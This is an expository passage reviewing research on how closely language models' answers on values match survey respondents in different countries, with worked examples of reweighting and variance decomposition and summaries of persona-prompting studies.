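Countries differ in their mix of people, so a gap in values between two countries could reflect their social composition rather than nationality itself. Bulgaria is poorer than Sweden, for instance, and most of its Christians are Orthodox. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting respondents so that every country had roughly the same social composition.

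In the invented example below, two countries have 100 respondents each. Religious people score 0.60 and non-religious people 0.70, wherever they live.

| Country | Religious | Not religious | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0.62 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 0.68 |

The method, called inverse propensity weighting, divides each person's weight by the probability that someone with their characteristics lives in their country. Of the 100 religious people, 80 live in A, so each religious person in A has a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Each non-religious person in A has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The 80 religious people in A then count as 100, and so do the 20 non-religious people. The same calculation makes B half religious and half non-religious too. Both countries now average 0.65, and the gap is gone because the difference in composition caused all of it.

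With real data and 15 social variables, Wightman and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities. They trained a program to predict which of 30 countries each person came from using the social variables, and it was correct for 35% of people.

Unlike in the example, the gaps between countries hardly shrank. The standard deviation of the country averages fell by 1% for DeepSeek V4, 7% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15% for Mistral Large, which had the largest fall. For six of the ten models, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, composition could account for about 28% of the between-country variance for Mistral Large, but only 3% for DeepSeek V4.

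The test can't fully separate country from religion. When a country has few people of some denomination, there are hardly any respondents to give extra weight to, and religious denomination remained the least balanced variable after reweighting. It also had the widest gap of any social variable, so some of the remaining difference between countries could still be due to religion. Results for a single country can also depend on technical choices. Israel's average was about 0.02 below the overall average before reweighting. It rose almost to the overall average when Wightman and colleagues capped the most extreme weights, but stayed near its original value when they instead dropped the respondents who had those weights.

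### How much country and social position explain

Wightman and colleagues also tried to predict each person's alignment score from their country, their social characteristics or both. The 15 characteristics included education, occupation, income, religion, gender, generation and time spent online. They fitted each statistical model to nine-tenths of the respondents and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every respondent had been in a test group.

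Country explained 7.3% of the variance in scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. For every model, country explained about as much as the 15 social variables combined, or more. Taras and colleagues had found that occupation rivalled country as a way of grouping work values, but here occupation did so only in combination with the other 14 variables.

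Country and social position together explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the variance, well above what either explained alone. This supports the result of the reweighting test, because if country mattered only because of who lives there, adding it to the social variables would have improved the predictions very little.

Social position also seems to have similar effects across Europe. Wightman and colleagues compared a simple regression, which adds up a separate effect for each characteristic, with a more flexible method that can detect when one characteristic changes the effect of another, such as education mattering more in Poland than in Norway. The flexible method performed only moderately better.

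At least 57% of the variance remains unexplained for every model. Some of this is random error in people's answers, and some must come from differences in personality and experience among people of the same country and class. Political ideology is another likely source, because none of the 15 variables measures it. For text-davinci-003 in the American data, the gap between liberals and very conservative people was 0.060, nearly four times the 0.016 gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

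When Wightman and colleagues used only Schwartz's 21 portraits, country explained much less of the variance than before for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium 3.5, and less than the social variables did. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still explained far more than the social variables. Whether country or social position matters more therefore depends on both the questions and the model.

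### Closeness to a model and differences in values

These percentages are mostly higher than the 2 to 12% of variance in value priorities that Fischer and Schwartz found country explained, but the two results don't conflict. Fischer and Schwartz measured variance in people's values, while Wightman and colleagues measured variance in people's distance from one fixed set of answers. The choice of that set determines which disagreements affect the result.

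Suppose people in two countries answer two questions on a five-point scale. On the first, everyone in country A answers 2 and everyone in country B answers 4. On the second, half the people in each country answer 2 and half answer 4. The table shows the resulting alignment scores for two models.

| Model's answers | Scores in country A | Scores in country B | Variance explained by country |
|---|---|---|---|
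| 1 on the first question, 3 on the second | All 0.8 | All 0.6 | 100% |
| 3 on the first question, 1 on the second | Half 0.8, half 0.6 | Half 0.8, half 0.6 | 0% |

When a model answers 3, people who answer 2 and people who answer 4 are equally far from it, so their disagreement has no effect on the scores. Although the people and their values are the same in both rows, the first model's scores reflect only the question that divides the countries, and the second model's scores reflect only the question that divides neighbours.

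Small national differences can also add up over many questions, as in the earlier example of telling two nations apart. Suppose country accounts for 5% of the variance on each of 40 questions, the countries come in the same order on all of them, and people's answers within a country correlate at 0.1. If a model's answers are always at the same end of that order, each person's score depends on the average of their 40 answers. The between-country variance of this average is still 0.05, but the within-country variance falls from 0.95 to

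0.95 × (1 + 39 × 0.1) / 40 = 0.116

The country share of the scores is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.116), or 30%, six times the share for any single question. If the model were at one end on half the questions and the other end on the rest, the national differences would cancel out and country would explain nothing.

Real models are probably closer to the first case. Other studies found that models lean towards self-expression values, which would put them on the same side as Sweden on gay rights, gender equality and obedience. Countries also differ more on these subjects than on Schwartz's values, which helps to explain why country mattered more in the full set of questions than in the portraits.

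The models' use of middle answers explains less. Mistral Large often answers near the middle and has the lowest figure for country, as the example would suggest. But Claude Opus 4.6, which also favours the middle according to Wightman and colleagues' appendix, has the highest.

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared people's values with one another rather than with a model's. Using World Values Survey data from 59 countries, they matched pairs of groups that differed in only one characteristic, such as young women in two countries. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' answers was 0.478 when they differed in country, 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender.

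Groups therefore differ more by country than by any of the other four characteristics, as Hanel and colleagues also found. However, some of the groups seem to be very small. Chance makes the answers of small groups look more different than they are, so all five figures are probably too high.

### Prompts that describe a person's social position

If social position matters this much, mentioning it in a prompt should help a model predict people's answers. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested this on the same round of the European Social Survey with two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The models answered 42 questions in place of 685 real respondents per country.

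When the prompt gave Qwen only a person's gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Further details, such as education, income and political orientation, brought no consistent gain, and the predictions for individuals within a country were almost useless in every version. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries gave more accurate country averages than either model. Larger models may make better use of personal details.

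*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could answer as a typical member of each of 98 groups in Singapore, such as Chinese Buddhists. The data came from 2,012 respondents to the World Values Survey and covered 214 questions. GPT-4.1 predicted a group's most common answer 57.4% of the time. Models were generally more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas.

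Every group had the same most common answer on only 49 of the 214 questions. The groups differed most on questions about religion and least on questions about trust. Asked how much they worried about a war involving Singapore, women over 35 most often answered "very much", while men of every age most often answered "not much". Tan and colleagues found that training smaller models on answers from some of the groups made the models' predictions more accurate for groups left out of the training, but widened the gaps between groups in how far off the predictions were.

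Models also do worse on religion elsewhere in Asia. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, using the same score as Santurkar and colleagues. GPT-4o mini scored about 90% on questions that mentioned religion and 95% on the rest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly. These scores are for whole populations. The study's evidence on minorities comes from a separate test of stereotypes in India, in which GPT-4o mini tended to rate negative descriptions of Sunni and Shia Muslims as more plausible than positive ones, and did the opposite for Hindus.

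The social characteristics that matter can also change between countries. Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro (*Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, 2025) gave several older models the characteristics of survey respondents in Chile and the United States and asked them to predict each person's vote and opinion on abortion. GPT-4 correctly predicted 85% of American votes in the 2020 presidential election but only 62% of Chilean votes in the 2021 run-off. A conventional statistical model fitted to the same respondents correctly predicted 92% of the American votes and 90% of the Chilean ones, so the Chilean votes were not inherently much harder to predict.

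The accuracy of the predictions depended mainly on political identity and race in the United States, but more on gender, education and religion in Chile. The similar social patterns that Wightman and colleagues found across Europe may therefore not extend to other continents.
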